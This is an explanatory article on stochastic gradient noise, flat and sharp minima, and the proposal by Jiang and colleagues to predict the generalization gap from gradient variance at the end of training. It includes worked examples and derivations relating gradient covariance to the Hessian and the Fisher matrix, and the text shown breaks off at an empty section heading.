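# Gradient noise at the end of training as a measure of flatness and a predictor of generalization

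## What are gradient noise, flat minima and the generalization gap?

Gradient noise is the random error in each step of a neural network's training that comes from computing the step on a small sample of the data, mostly to save time, instead of on all of it. A 2019 proposal uses the size of this noise near the end of training to predict how well the network will do on new data. The proposal draws on the flat minima hypothesis, an older and disputed idea that a network does better on new data if small changes to its parameters barely affect its error on the training data.

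### Training by stochastic gradient descent

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, its weights, which one can write as a single long vector $w$. An image classifier, for example, turns an image into a score for each possible label. Training starts from random weights and a set of $N$ examples with known labels. A loss function $\ell_i(w)$ gives a number, usually never negative, for how far the network's output on example $i$ is from the right label. The training loss is the average over all the examples:

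$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(w)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ is the vector of slopes of the training loss, one for each weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers the loss. Gradient descent repeats that step many times, but each step needs a pass through all $N$ training examples, which is slow when $N$ is in the tens of thousands or millions.

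Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses an estimate instead. At step $t$ the algorithm draws a random minibatch $\mathcal{B}_t$ of $B$ examples, averages their gradients and moves the weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{B}_t} g_i(w_t), \qquad g_i(w) = \nabla \ell_i(w)$$

The vector $g_i$ is the example gradient of example $i$, and the average of these vectors over the minibatch is the minibatch gradient. $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. $B$ is the batch size, and *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar et al., 2016) gives 32 to 512 as its typical range. The learning rate, the batch size, and the number and width of the network's layers are hyperparameters, meaning settings that a person chooses before training and that training does not adjust.

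People minimize training loss to get low error on examples outside the training set, but networks that fit their training data almost perfectly can differ a lot in that error. The generalization gap is the error on unseen data minus the error on the training data, where a classifier's error is the share of examples it labels wrongly. Researchers estimate the error on unseen data with a test set that they keep out of training. In experiments by Keskar and colleagues, one network trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset labelled 99.99% of its training images correctly but only 89.24% of the test images, a gap of 10.75 percentage points. The same architecture trained with much larger batches also reached 99.99% on the training images but only 87.26% on the test images, a gap of 12.73 points.

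"Generalization gap" has two meanings. Keskar and colleagues, and others who write about large batches, use it for the drop in test accuracy from small-batch to large-batch training, which is 1.98 points in this example. The 2019 proposal is about the difference between test and training error.

### The scatter of the gradients

Different examples pull the weights in different directions. The gradient covariance $\Sigma$ describes how widely the example gradients scatter around their average, which is the full gradient $\nabla L$:

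$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (g_i - \nabla L)(g_i - \nabla L)^{\top}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ has one row and one column per weight. A diagonal entry is the variance of one weight's slope across the examples, and an off-diagonal entry measures how the slopes of two weights vary together. The trace of $\Sigma$, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the gradient variance per example. It equals the average squared distance between an example gradient and the full gradient.

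A minibatch gradient equals the full gradient on average, but any particular minibatch misses it by some amount. If the algorithm draws the $B$ examples independently, so that the same example can turn up twice, the minibatch gradient has covariance $\Sigma/B$. In practice, minibatches usually contain no repeats. Boresta, De Santis and Lucidi (2025), in *On the Batch Size Selection in Stochastic Gradient Methods Using No-Replacement Sampling*, derive the correction for that case. Without repeats, the draws are slightly negatively correlated, since picking one example rules it out for the next draw. To find out by how much, consider a batch that contains the whole dataset. Its gradient is the full gradient, so its variance must be zero, and this forces the covariance between any two draws to be $-1/(N-1)$ times the variance per example. Putting that value back into the formula for a batch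 of any size gives

$$\text{variance per minibatch} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{B}\cdot\frac{N-B}{N-1}$$

*Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) shows that the same factor multiplies the entire covariance matrix. Some authors write the factor as $1 - B/N$. The two forms agree because the second is used with a covariance whose denominator is $N-1$ instead of $N$ (Zantedeschi and Muthuraman, 2026, *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*).

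A made-up case with three examples and two weights makes this concrete. Let the example gradients be $g_1 = (3, 1)$, $g_2 = (0, 1)$ and $g_3 = (0, -2)$. Their average, the full gradient, is $(1, 0)$. The deviations from it are $(2, 1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -2)$, which give

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \operatorname{tr}\Sigma = 4$$

There are three possible minibatches of two different examples, with gradients $(1.5, 1)$, $(1.5, -0.5)$ and $(0, -0.5)$. Their squared distances from the full gradient $(1, 0)$ are 1.25, 0.5 and 1.25, so the variance per minibatch is 1. The formula gives the same value, $\frac{4}{2} \cdot \frac{3-2}{3-1} = 1$. If a minibatch could contain the same example twice, the variance would be 2. The full gradient is zero for the second weight, so gradient descent would not change that weight, but each of the three minibatches would.

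The correction hardly matters at realistic dataset and batch sizes. With 50,000 examples and a batch size of 128, it is about 0.997, which is why most authors write $\Sigma/B$. If the batch holds a tenth of the data, it is about 0.9.

Zantedeschi and Muthuraman stress that the batch size changes how large the noise is but not its shape. In the example, the variance along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$ is three times the variance across it at every batch size that leaves any noise. The learning rate multiplies the gradient, so the noise in a single step has covariance $\eta^2\Sigma/B$. To keep the noise per step constant, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, raise the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. Covering a given stretch of the descent takes about $1/\eta$ steps, and the covariance of their noise adds up to roughly $\eta\Sigma/B$.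 This is why $\eta/B$ is often called the "temperature" of SGD.

$\Sigma$ also depends on the weights. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu et al., 2021) describes the extreme case. If per-example losses are nonnegative and the training loss is exactly zero, every example's loss is at its minimum, so every example's gradient is zero and the noise vanishes at any batch size. It is therefore hard to compare the gradient variances of two networks unless their training losses are similar.

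### Flat and sharp minima

Near the end of training the weights are typically close to a minimum of the training loss, where the slopes are nearly zero and what distinguishes one solution from another is the curvature around it. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, again with one row and one column per weight. For a small displacement $\delta$ away from a minimum,

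$$L(w+\delta) \approx L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

The eigenvalues of $H$ are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Moving a distance $r$ along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda r^2$, so the largest eigenvalue determines the rise in the worst direction. The trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, determines the average rise. If every weight receives an independent random nudge with mean zero and variance $s^2$, the loss rises by about $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2\operatorname{tr}H$ on average.

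A network with two weights can have two minima with the same training loss of 0.01 but different curvature. In this example, the Hessian eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5 at the first minimum and 100 and 0.5 at the second. Moving the weights by 0.1 in the most curved direction raises the loss to 0.015 at the first minimum, which is flat, and to 0.51 at the second, which is sharp.

Both measures agree on which minimum is sharper in this example, but they can disagree. With 1,000 weights, a minimum with curvature 1 in every direction has a trace of 1,000 and a largest eigenvalue of 1. A minimum with curvature 100 in one direction and zero in the others has a trace of 100 and a largest eigenvalue of 100. The first is sharper by the trace and the second by the largest eigenvalue, so a claim about flatness is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep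 Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) describes two other measures in use: the volume of the region around the minimum where the loss stays within some tolerance, and the highest loss within a small ball around it. According to *Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025), researchers first favoured the largest eigenvalue, and the trace is now the leading choice.

### The flatness idea before 2019

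Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, developed an idea from their earlier paper *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994). They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant, and they argued from description length that such a minimum should generalize well. Each bit used to describe a weight halves the range in which it can lie, so a weight between −8 and 8 takes about three bits if an error of up to 1 either way does no harm, and about nine if it has to be right to within 1/64. A flat minimum thus takes fewer bits to describe, and according to the minimum description length principle, simpler descriptions tend to fit new data better.

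They also built an algorithm that searches for such regions. In one test, networks learned from 200 noisy points to tell which side of a line a point lay on, and the best possible error rate was 9.27%. Ten ordinarily trained networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that rate, while ten trained with the flat-minimum search ended 0 to 0.25 points above it. The search also switched off all but one of the hidden units, so either flatness or simplicity could explain the lower error, though they argue that the two are much the same thing.

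The idea became prominent in deep learning through Keskar and colleagues, who asked why networks trained with large batches generalize worse. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches of a tenth of the training data, five times each, until the loss stopped improving. Hessian eigenvalues took too much computation, so they searched a tiny box around each solution for the highest training loss. They reported the rise in loss, scaled as a percentage, as the solution's sharpness.

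| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
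| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

In every row, the large-batch solution is sharper, by a factor of about 9 to 220, and less accurate on test data. But the increase in sharpness is a poor predictor of the drop in accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose more than 160-fold while test accuracy fell by about 0.2 percentage points.

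Keskar and colleagues attributed the pattern to gradient noise. They argued that the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of sharp basins until they reach one flat enough that the noise no longer dislodges them, and that large batches have too little noise for this. In two of the networks, test accuracy fell markedly beyond a certain batch size, about 500 in one and 15,000 in the other, and sharpness largely stopped rising around the same point. This fits their explanation, but the experiments varied only the batch size, which might affect sharpness and accuracy separately.

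Researchers have contested the flatness idea since 2017. Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling the weights of common networks can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes. Hoffer and colleagues found that large-batch training no longer reduced test accuracy when it had as many weight updates as small-batch training and an adjusted learning rate and normalization. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) still calls it a widely held explanation that SGD favours flatter minima and that these generalize better. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025), however, shows that flat solutions can generalize poorly even in convex problems, where the loss has no separate valleys.

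In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) proposed that gradient noise captures a type of flatness. They measured the variance of the gradients once training had reached a fixed low loss, which takes little compute because it requires no second derivatives. Across thousands of image classifiers, a lower final gradient variance tended to go with a smaller generalization gap, and they suggested studying it further as a predictor.

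## What exactly is the proposed measure, and how is it computed?

Jiang and colleagues train each network until its cross-entropy on the training data falls to 0.01, then measure how much the gradient of the loss varies across training examples. For each example, cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. A network that gives every right label a probability of 99% has a cross-entropy of about 0.01.

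### The definition

Equation 66 of their paper defines the final gradient variance as

$$\mu_{\text{grad-noise-final}}(f_w) = \operatorname{Var}_{(X,y)\sim S}\big(\nabla_w\,\ell(f_w(X),y)\big)$$

Here $X$ is an image, $y$ is its label, $S$ is the training set and $f_w$ is the network with its final weights $w$. The vector inside the brackets is the example gradient. The loss $\ell$ is cross-entropy without weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Including the penalty would not change the measure, because it adds the same vector to every example gradient.

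Equation 65 defines the same quantity for an early point in training:

$$\mu_{\text{grad-noise-epoch1}}(f_w) = \operatorname{Var}_{(X,y)\sim S}\big(\nabla_w\,\ell(f_{w^1}(X),y)\big)$$

The weights $w^1$ are those after the first epoch, or one pass through the training set. At that point the networks differ in both their loss and the number of steps they have taken. One epoch on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes 1,563 steps at a batch size of 32 and 391 steps at 128. The early measure therefore reflects both the scatter of the gradients and how far training has progressed, and it predicted generalization much less well than the final measure.

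### What the formula leaves open

Read literally, equation 66 gives the variance of the gradient across single examples, because each sample is one image and its label. But Jiang and colleagues introduce the measure as the noise of SGD and explain its link to generalization by "smaller noises in the minibatch gradient", so a reader could also compute the variance across minibatches, using each network's training batch size.

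The batch size used for the measurement matters because they trained networks at batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128. Suppose three solutions have the same scatter of example gradients, with $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma = 64$. The variance of the minibatch gradient is then 2 at a batch size of 32, 1 at 64 and 0.5 at 128. Measuring each network at its own batch size therefore introduces a fourfold difference between the smallest and largest batches that is unrelated to the solutions. In their experiments, smaller batches mostly went with smaller generalization gaps, so this difference makes the networks that generalize better look noisier, the opposite of what the measure predicts.

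The measure still tended to order networks correctly when only the batch size varied. This suggests that the variance was computed per example, or with one batch size for all networks. But small batches could instead have led to solutions whose variance per example was more than four times lower. A common batch size is the better choice. Flatness is a property of the solution, so a measure of it should not depend on how many examples are averaged during measurement.

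The formula also doesn't define the variance of a vector. Each weight has its own variance, and these can be summed, which gives $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, or averaged, which gives $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ divided by the number of weights. The two versions always rank networks of the same size in the same order, but they can disagree when sizes differ. Jiang and colleagues varied the width from 192 to 768 channels per layer and the depth from two to eight blocks of three convolutional layers. From the layer sizes they list, the smallest network has about 0.49 million weights and the largest about 46.6 million. The number of weights grows by a factor of about 16 from the narrowest network to the widest, and about 6 from the shallowest to the deepest.

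In a made-up example, two networks have two blocks each. The narrow one was trained with batches of 32 and has $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma = 64$. The wide one was trained with batches of 128 and has $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma = 128$.

| Version of the measure | Narrow network | Wide network | Noisier network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over weights, per example | 64 | 128 | Wide |
| Sum over weights, per minibatch | 2 | 1 | Narrow |
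| Average over weights, per example | 0.00013 | 0.000017 | Narrow |
| Average over weights, per minibatch | 0.0000041 | 0.00000013 | Narrow |

Only the sum per example ranks the wide network as the noisier one. When only depth varied, the number of weights alone had a Kendall's τ (a rank correlation from −1 to 1) of −0.909 with the generalization gap, so deeper networks nearly always had smaller gaps. Averaging, which divides by the number of weights, would push the measure towards that order whatever the gradients were, and so overstate how well gradient noise predicts generalization. Jiang and colleagues report a far weaker correlation for the final gradient variance across depths, so they may have used the sum.

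The paper links to no code that would settle either question, and its pseudocode covers only the searches for sharpness, so later work has had to choose its own answers. For example, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), a benchmark that reimplements the measure, takes the variance across minibatches at the final solution. Values from different papers are therefore not comparable unless the papers state the batch size and how they combined the weights.

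### Estimating it step by step

An estimate that avoids these problems can go as follows.

1. Freeze the weights when the training loss reaches 0.01, and switch off dropout.
2. Fold each batch normalization layer into the convolution before it.
3. Draw $K$ random minibatches, with the same batch size $B$ for every network in the comparison, and compute the gradient $\hat g_k$ of each one at the frozen weights.
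4. Keep two running totals: the vector $m = \sum_k \hat g_k$ and the number $s = \sum_k \lVert \hat g_k\rVert^2$.
5. Compute the variance per minibatch, $V_B = \dfrac{s - \lVert m\rVert^2/K}{K-1}$.
6. Multiply $V_B$ by $B\,\dfrac{N-1}{N-B}$ to get $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, the variance per example, for a training set of $N$ examples.

We can check the computation on the three-example case from the previous section. Its minibatch gradients were $(1.5, 1)$, $(1.5, -0.5)$ and $(0, -0.5)$. Their squared lengths add up to $s = 6$, and the gradients sum to $m = (3, 0)$, which has squared length 9. Because these are all the possible minibatches rather than a sample, the divisor is $K$ instead of $K-1$, and the variance per minibatch is $(6 - 9/3)/3 = 1$. Multiplying by $2\cdot\frac{2}{1}$ gives 4, which matches the trace computed directly from the example gradients.

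The second step needs more explanation. Batch normalization rescales each channel of a layer's output. During training it subtracts the channel's mean over the minibatch, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by a learned number $\gamma$ and adds another learned number $\beta$. The output for one image then depends on the other images in the minibatch, so the image has no gradient of its own. After training, the layer uses fixed running averages $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ instead, and it becomes a plain rescaling that one can merge into the weights $w$ and offset $b$ of the convolution before it:

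$$w' = \frac{\gamma\,w}{\hat\sigma}, \qquad b' = \frac{\gamma\,(b-\hat\mu)}{\hat\sigma} + \beta$$

Folding also removes an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying the weights and offset of a normalized convolution by 10 leaves the network's output the same, because the normalization cancels the change. But the gradient with respect to those weights becomes 10 times smaller and its variance 100 times smaller, so the network looks much flatter even though its output is the same. Folding prevents this because $\hat\sigma$ also becomes 10 times larger, which leaves $w'$ unchanged. Jiang and colleagues removed batch normalization in this way before computing any of their measures, citing the proof by Dinh and colleagues that rescaling can change sharpness.

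The measure still depends on the relative scale of the layers. Many networks, including those in the 2019 study, use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and keep positive ones unchanged. Doubling the weights and offsets of one layer and halving the weights of the next leaves the network's function unchanged, but it changes the gradient variance, just as it changes sharpness. If each of the two layers contributes 32 to a trace of 64, the rescaling reduces the first layer's contribution to 8 and raises the second's to 128, for a total of 136. People don't deliberately rescale trained networks, but weight decay, which the 2019 study varied, also changes the size of the weights.

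*Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters* (2020) uses a ratio that doesn't change when a weight is rescaled. For each weight, the ratio is the squared mean of its gradient over the data divided by the gradient's variance. Rescaling the weight changes both by the same factor, which cancels. This gives one number per weight, so getting a single number for the network requires choosing how to combine them.

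### What it costs, and how precise it is

Each minibatch gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, about as much compute as one training step. With 100 minibatches of 128 images, the estimate takes about a quarter of an epoch on CIFAR-10. The only extra storage is one vector the size of the weights and one number.

The full Hessian is impractically large. For the smallest network in the study it has about 240 billion entries, or nearly a terabyte at four bytes each, and for the largest it would take nearly nine petabytes. But the trace and largest eigenvalue can be estimated without the full matrix, by multiplying the Hessian by vectors, and each product takes only about as much compute as a few gradients. If the vector $v$ has random entries of +1 and −1, then $v^\top H v$ equals the trace on average, and repeatedly multiplying one vector by the Hessian gives an increasingly accurate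 estimate of the largest eigenvalue. The gradient variance takes less compute than these methods by a modest factor and is simpler to program.

The sharpness searches in the 2019 study can take more computation. To find how large a random disturbance of the weights the network tolerates, the algorithm repeatedly halves a range of disturbance sizes. At each size it tries several random disturbances, and it estimates the accuracy under each one from several minibatches. Ten halvings, ten disturbances per size and ten minibatches per disturbance require 1,000 forward passes.

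Precision is a bigger concern than the amount of computation. An average loss of 0.01 over 50,000 images can come from 100 images with a loss of 5 each while the rest have a loss near zero. Those 100 images would account for almost all of the gradient variance. A sample of 100 minibatches of 32 would contain about six of them, give or take two or three, so the estimate could easily be off by 40%. If training leaves a few badly fitted images, a pass through the whole training set is worth the extra computation.

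Jiang and colleagues don't report how many gradients they used. Across five runs of their experiments, the two gradient-variance measures were the least repeatable. The standard deviation of the overall τ was 0.031 for the variance at the end of training and 0.048 for the variance after the first epoch, and at most 0.008 for every other complexity measure. Either estimates from too few examples or real differences between runs would produce this pattern.

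### Why the networks stop at the same loss

Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when it reached a fixed training loss, and discarded the fewer than 5% of networks that never reached it. If every network trained for the same number of epochs, the faster ones would fit the training data more closely, and Jiang and colleagues noticed that training loss can then predict generalization very well. Gradient variance would also predict it, because it shrinks along with the loss. They preferred the loss to the training error because the error fluctuates more during training and no longer distinguishes between networks once it reaches zero.

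The match was only approximate because they estimated the loss from 100 random minibatches, as repeatedly evaluating it on all the training data would have taken too much computation. The final losses were centred on 0.01 with a long tail, and they varied enough for the loss to have a τ of 0.149 with the generalization gap.

Small differences in final training loss can produce proportionally larger differences in gradient variance. When a network gives the right label a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ small, the loss is about $\varepsilon$ and its slope with respect to the network's output scores is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the variance is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. If the loss is spread evenly over the images, a network that stops at a loss of 0.02 instead of 0.01 has about four times the gradient variance, other things being equal. If the loss comes from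 a few badly fitted images, doubling their number doubles both the loss and the variance.

Networks with the same average loss can have different gradient variances, so the measure can still differ between them. A network with a loss of 0.01 on every image has the same average loss as the one with a loss of 5 on 100 images and almost none on the rest. If the probability missing from the right label goes to a single wrong label, the average squared slope of the loss with respect to the output scores is about 20 times larger in the second network.

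The choice of 0.01 as the stopping loss matters too. When Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a loss of 0.1 instead, the overall τ of their best sharpness measure fell from 0.484 to 0.361. By the reasoning above, gradient variance would be 10 to 100 times larger at a loss of 0.1 than at 0.01.

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, which adds noise to the gradients, as lecture slides from the University of Toronto explain. Equation 66 has no symbol for these random choices, so the natural reading is that dropout is off during the measurement. With dropout on, the total variance would be the scatter between examples plus the scatter that the random choices cause. The study used dropout probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and more dropout nearly always went with a smaller generalization gap, so leaving it on would add noise to the networks that tend to generalize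 best.

Data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the images such as shifted or mirrored ones, would change the measure in a similar way, because the gradient would also vary between copies of the same image. Jiang and colleagues left it out for a different reason. Networks trained with augmentation often could not reach a loss of 0.01, and they tend to generalize better, so any measure that reflects the training loss could distinguish them by their loss alone. Augmentation is standard practice for image classifiers, so the study's results come from networks trained in an unusual way.

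## Why would gradient variance say anything about flatness?

The gradient on each example is the product of how wrong the network is on that example and how strongly its output responds to the weights. Near a minimum, the curvature of the training loss depends mostly on the second factor. If two networks are equally wrong, the one with larger gradients should therefore have the more responsive output and the sharper minimum. Jiang and colleagues did not derive this link and pointed only to the stability of training at large learning rates. The derivation is short for squared loss and needs one main assumption, but it can fail badly for cross-entropy, which their networks used.

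### Squared loss

Suppose that a network has a single output $f_i(w)$ for example $i$, and that the right answer is a number $y_i$. The loss is half the square of the residual $r_i = f_i - y_i$, which gives

$$\ell_i = \tfrac{1}{2}r_i^2, \qquad g_i = r_i\,\nabla f_i$$

The vector $\nabla f_i$ is the output gradient, which contains the slopes of the network's output rather than of its loss. Since $r_i^2 = 2\ell_i$, the squared length of an example gradient is $2\ell_i\lVert\nabla f_i\rVert^2$, and the gradient variance per example is

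$$\operatorname{tr}\Sigma = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i\,\lVert\nabla f_i\rVert^2 - \lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$$

The last term is close to zero near a minimum. The Hessian of the same loss has two parts:

$$H = G + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\nabla^2 f_i, \qquad G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla f_i\,\nabla f_i^{\top}$$

$G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which contains only first derivatives of the output. Its trace is the average squared length of the output gradients. The rest of the Hessian shrinks with the residuals and vanishes at interpolation.

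Now suppose that examples with a high loss have neither longer nor shorter output gradients than the rest. The average of the product in the first formula is then the product of the averages:

$$\operatorname{tr}\Sigma \approx 2\,L\,\operatorname{tr}G$$

At a training loss of 0.01, a network with a Gauss–Newton trace of 500 has a gradient variance of about 10, and one with a trace of 1,000 has a variance of about 20. Ranking networks by gradient variance therefore also ranks them by curvature if they all stop at the same loss.

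*Power-law escape rate of SGD* (Mori, Ziyin and colleagues, 2021) derives the same relation for whole matrices, in which the covariance of the minibatch gradient is about $2L/B$ times the Hessian. The paper calls the assumption about losses and output gradients the decoupling approximation. It argues that the approximation is plausible for large networks, whose output gradients behave like random vectors, and reports experiments that support it throughout training.

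Without decoupling, the formula can be far off. Suppose two examples have output gradients with squared lengths of 1 and 9, so that $\operatorname{tr}G = 5$. If both have a loss of 0.01, the average squared gradient is 0.1. If the mean loss stays the same, the average is 0.18 when the second example has all of the loss and 0.02 when the first does. The formula gives 0.1 in all three cases, because the mean loss and the Gauss–Newton trace don't change.

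Wang and Wu (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, object that neither theory nor experiment supports the relation for the full matrix, but they prove weaker versions of it. One concerns how much the noise raises the loss in a single step, which near a minimum depends on $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma G)$. They divide this trace by the value that the matrix relation predicts, so a ratio of 1 means that the relation gives the correct trace. For linear models with random Gaussian inputs and enough data, the ratio is close to 1 at any weights. The guarantee is much looser for networks with one hidden layer and units such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero. With a slope of 0.1, the theorem only places the ratio between about 0.01 and 100.

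In their small experiments with two-layer ReLU networks and four-layer linear networks, the ratio was close to 1. But they measured it at randomly chosen weights, and training may reach weights where losses and output gradients are related. They also prove that, for linear models, the noise along a fixed direction is roughly proportional to the curvature along it. If this holds for every direction in a full set of perpendicular directions, summing over them gives the trace formula.

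The gradient covariance can resemble $G$ more closely than $H$, because the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, whereas the variance of the gradient can't be negative in any direction. *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II* (2021) shows that, under fairly general conditions, the Hessian has negative eigenvalues at points arbitrarily close to a global minimum. For example, suppose a ReLU unit with two weights, $f(x) = w_2\max(0, w_1x)$, has an input of 1, a target of 1, and both weights equal to 1.049, so that its output is 1.1 and the residual is 0.1. The Hessian then has eigenvalues of 2.3 and −0.1, and the Gauss–Newton matrix has eigenvalues of 2.2 and 0.

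The two matrices have the same trace in this example, as they do for ReLU networks in general. The network's output is piecewise linear in any single weight, so its second derivative with respect to that weight is zero except at the kinks. The part of the Hessian that depends on the residuals therefore has zeros on its diagonal and adds nothing to the trace, though it can change the largest eigenvalue.

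At interpolation, both the loss and the noise are zero, so Ziyin and colleagues treat two kinds of minimum separately. Where some loss remains at the minimum, that loss sets the size of the noise. Around a global minimum with zero loss, the noise and the loss grow together as the weights move away, so the noise covariance is still about $2L/B$ times the Hessian.

### Cross-entropy

With two classes, a classifier needs only one output score, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the probability that the network gives to the wrong class for example $i$. The loss is $-\ln(1-\varepsilon_i)$. Its slope with respect to the score has size $\varepsilon_i$, and its second derivative is $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. The mean squared gradient and the Gauss–Newton trace are therefore

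$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert g_i\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \varepsilon_i^2\,\lVert\nabla f_i\rVert^2, \qquad \operatorname{tr}G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\,\lVert\nabla f_i\rVert^2$$

Under squared loss, every example has the same weight in the curvature. Here the weight depends on how well the network fits the example, and a badly fitted example has very different weights in the two sums. The weight in the squared gradient rises towards 1 as $\varepsilon$ does, while the weight in the curvature peaks at 0.25, when $\varepsilon$ is one half, and then falls to zero. For example, if a training image has the wrong label and the network gives that label a probability of 1%, then $\varepsilon$ is 0.99, and the image has a weight of 0.98 in the squared gradient but only 0.0099 in the curvature.

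If the loss is low and spread evenly over the examples, each $\varepsilon_i$ is about equal to $L$, so the two sums differ by a factor of about $L$ and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma \approx L\operatorname{tr}G$. This is the squared-loss formula without the 2. The relation fails when the loss is spread unevenly, as the table below shows for 100 examples with a mean loss of 0.01 and output gradients all of length 1.

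| Examples that share the loss | Loss on each | Probability of the wrong class | Mean squared gradient | Gauss–Newton trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.0009 | 0.0086 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.0031 | 0.0048 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.632 | 0.0040 | 0.0023 |

From the first row to the last, the mean squared gradient rises fortyfold while the curvature trace falls by a factor of about four. The last solution is therefore the sharpest of the four by gradient variance but the flattest by the trace. The two measures would not conflict with squared loss, because the same 100 examples would have a mean squared gradient of 0.02 and a trace of 1 in every row.

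The choice of flatness measure matters here too. If the output gradients are perpendicular to each other, each example adds one eigenvalue to the Gauss–Newton matrix, equal to a hundredth of its curvature weight. The largest eigenvalue is then about 0.0001 in the first row and 0.0023 in the last, an increase by a factor of 24. In this example gradient variance agrees with the largest eigenvalue and contradicts the trace. (Subtracting the squared length of the full gradient, which turns the mean squared gradient into the variance, takes 1% off every row.)

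The networks in the 2019 study could have been anywhere in this range. Jiang and colleagues report a training accuracy above 99% for all of them. A network with a loss of 1 on each of 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and almost none on the rest, would meet that condition and have a mean loss of 0.01, as in the last row.

### Why the gradient covariance is not the Hessian

Another argument for treating the gradient covariance as curvature is statistical. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a model's predicted probabilities change when its weights change. This matrix is the average outer product of the loss gradient with itself, with labels drawn at random from the model's own predictions. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, it equals the Gauss–Newton matrix. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) argues from this that the gradient covariance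 is approximately the Hessian.

But the gradient covariance uses the labels in the training set, not labels drawn from the model. The average outer product of these gradients is usually called the empirical Fisher matrix, and its trace is the mean squared gradient. The two-class case shows how different it can be. For an example with wrong-class probability $\varepsilon$, the model produces the right label with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and the squared slope is then $\varepsilon^2$. It produces the wrong label with probability $\varepsilon$, and the squared slope is then $(1-\varepsilon)^2$. The average is

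$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon)^2 = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

which is exactly the example's weight in the curvature. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the two terms are 0.000099 and 0.0098, so 99% of the Fisher matrix comes from wrong labels that the model would produce once in a hundred draws. The empirical Fisher matrix leaves these out, because each training image has only its one given label.

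The two matrices agree if the training labels look like draws from the model's predictions. In the first row of the table, each of the 100 examples has a 1% probability of the wrong class, so draws from the model would include about one wrong label, but the training set has none. One such label would add about 0.98 to the sum of squared gradients and raise the mean to about 0.0099, the same as the curvature trace. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, make the general point that, because the training labels are fixed, the predictions match them only if every right label has a probability of 1. A network with finite weights cannot reach that.

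Papers in this literature use "empirical Fisher" to mean different things, which makes them easy to misread. Wang and Wu use it for the Gauss–Newton matrix. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) uses it for an estimate based on labels drawn from the model.

### Does noise grow faster than curvature?

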